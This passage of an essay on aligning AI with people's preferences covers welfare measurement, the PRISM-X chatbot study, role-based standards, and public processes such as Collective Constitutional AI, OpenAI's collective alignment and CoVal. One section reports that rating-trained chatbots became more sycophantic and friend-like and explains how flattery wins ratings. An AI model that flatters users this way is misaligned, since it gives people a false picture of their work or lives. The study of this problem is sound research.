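Other people may also have deliberately shaped a person's preferences. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that anyone who can change society's values can bias a system that follows them. VCG payments wouldn't prevent this, because they reward people for reporting their preferences honestly, wherever those preferences came from.

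### Preferences as a measure of welfare

Even a harmless and well-informed preference can be hard to measure. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6 percent, meaning people valued the future more than the present, to infinity, meaning they gave the future no value. The estimates varied partly because researchers asked in different ways. Similarly, watching an environmentalist drive fast suggests a different preference from the one she would state if we asked her how people should drive.

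PRISM-X found a similar gap with chatbots. People's ratings and the amounts they said they would pay agreed on the best chatbot 72 percent of the time. Explicit judgments like these agreed with behavior, such as which chatbot people wrote to most, only about 30 to 39 percent of the time. Training on engagement will therefore often favor a different chatbot than training on ratings.

People's general wishes seem fairly stable. After two years, 92 percent of the PRISM-X participants agreed that their earlier description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. This partly answers Ghafouri and colleagues, who say that developers should check whether labelers have stable preferences before fitting a reward to each labeler. But people can easily agree with a general description they wrote themselves and still choose inconsistently between particular answers.

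A stable preference may also be bad for the person who holds it. In PRISM-X, the two chatbots trained on participants' ratings scored 0.5 points higher than the other two for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to chatbots with both traits, even after Kirk and colleagues accounted for answer length. Combining these figures suggests that the two traits explain nearly 2 points of a lead of about 7 points in ratings. That estimate is rough, because a language model scored the traits and people may have liked the answers for other reasons.

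The study took participants 52 minutes on average, too short to show whether flattering chatbots leave people worse off in the long run. But the result shows how a reward model can learn to satisfy people's preferences while harming their welfare. If flattery pleases people today but gives them a false picture of their work or relationships, their comparisons reflect only the pleasure. Adding more labelers or changing the welfare function doesn't fix this when nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

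Developers could ask people to compare outcomes instead of individual answers. In the study of heart transplants discussed earlier, Zilberstein and colleagues asked participants to compare the long-run outcomes of whole policies. They argue that asking which of two patients should get a heart confuses the means with the ends. If people compared chatbots by their outcomes, they might choose one whose users make fewer bad decisions over one whose users enjoy every conversation. Developers would need to know the long-run effects of their policies, which are much harder to predict for chatbots than for transplants.

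### Standards instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that a preference for one answer over another leaves out the reasons behind it, such as a belief that the other answer is cruel or dishonest. They also share the earlier objection that some values are incommensurable. They add that expected utility theory shows how to pursue preferences consistently but not which preferences are acceptable.

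"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. A good doctor has a duty not to simply prescribe whatever patients or the public like most, and a good assistant would have a similar duty. On this view, a sycophantic chatbot fails at its role even if every user prefers it.

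Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reach a related conclusion in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They think developers owe a justification to the people an AI system affects, including people who disagree about what is valuable. Developers can't provide one by making the system follow its user's intentions or be "helpful, honest and harmless", because these goals leave open how to treat different people's competing claims. Gabriel and Keeling therefore want to align AI with principles that come from a fair process.

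A defender of preferences can reply that people negotiate over standards because they prefer different ones. If they can't agree, they have to vote or compromise, which again raises the questions of who counts, how much weight each person gets, and which voting rule to use. Requiring everyone's agreement would avoid a vote but give each person a veto.

These objections show that standards can't replace aggregation, but what people aggregate can still matter. When people debate a standard, they have to give reasons that others can challenge, and they can rule out flattery even if they enjoy it. A standard also covers answers that nobody has compared. Where several answers are acceptable, such as a short recipe and a long one, people's preferences can still decide between them.

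### Letting the public decide

In 2023, the company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tested a public process for writing a constitution, the list of principles a language model uses to judge answers in a training method called Constitutional AI. They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

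The organizers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. Participants voted on proposed principles and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers removed duplicates, offensive statements and those they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they excluded the statement that an AI should report illegal activity because the model had no way to do so.

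An algorithm then sorted participants into two groups by their votes, one almost twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that did. This is a Nash product, and it gives both groups the same influence despite their different sizes. The organizers kept statements that scored above about 0.72, which gave the new constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own.

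Suppose 95 percent of the larger group and 74 percent of the smaller group support a statement. About 88 percent of all participants support it, but it fails because its score is 0.70. A statement that 86 percent of each group supports passes with a score of 0.74.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The product protects the smaller of the two groups, because a statement that half of that group rejects can't score above 0.5, but it doesn't protect minorities that the algorithm fails to separate. If a tenth of each group strongly rejects a statement and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes easily.

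Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less social bias in nine categories and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. These results show that public input needn't make a model worse. The team had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so it's unclear whether the public model behaves as the public asked.

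OpenAI formed a similar team after a grant program for democratic input to AI. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive topics. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

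People agreed with that ranking about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed with it most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the proposals matched what they meant.

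The participants therefore had an advisory role, and OpenAI kept the final decision. OpenAI gives the good reason that people who judge a single answer may not consider the effect of a chatbot giving similar answers to millions of others, for example if someone uses it for large-scale political persuasion. This is a reason to give participants more context and time, but it doesn't show that a company should have the last word on how to weigh the risks. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it continues to invest in public feedback of this kind.

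The same participants also gave reasons for their rankings. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. Participants had rated these criteria from −10 to 10. When a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, for example, participants' ratings show that on average they opposed helping, even within the law. Developers can inspect, debate or exclude such criteria, which they can't do with a comparison alone.

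Turning the criteria into a score again requires weights. Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants could rate criteria they wrote themselves, but nobody else saw those criteria. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. A shorter version keeps, for each prompt, up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

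In a follow-up test with 982 people, scores from both versions predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60 percent of the time and matched the order of two answers in the crowd's combined ranking about 75 percent of the time. Written reasons thus predict the group's average better than they predict an individual's choices. The shorter version does about as well as the full one, even though it drops the criteria people disagree on.
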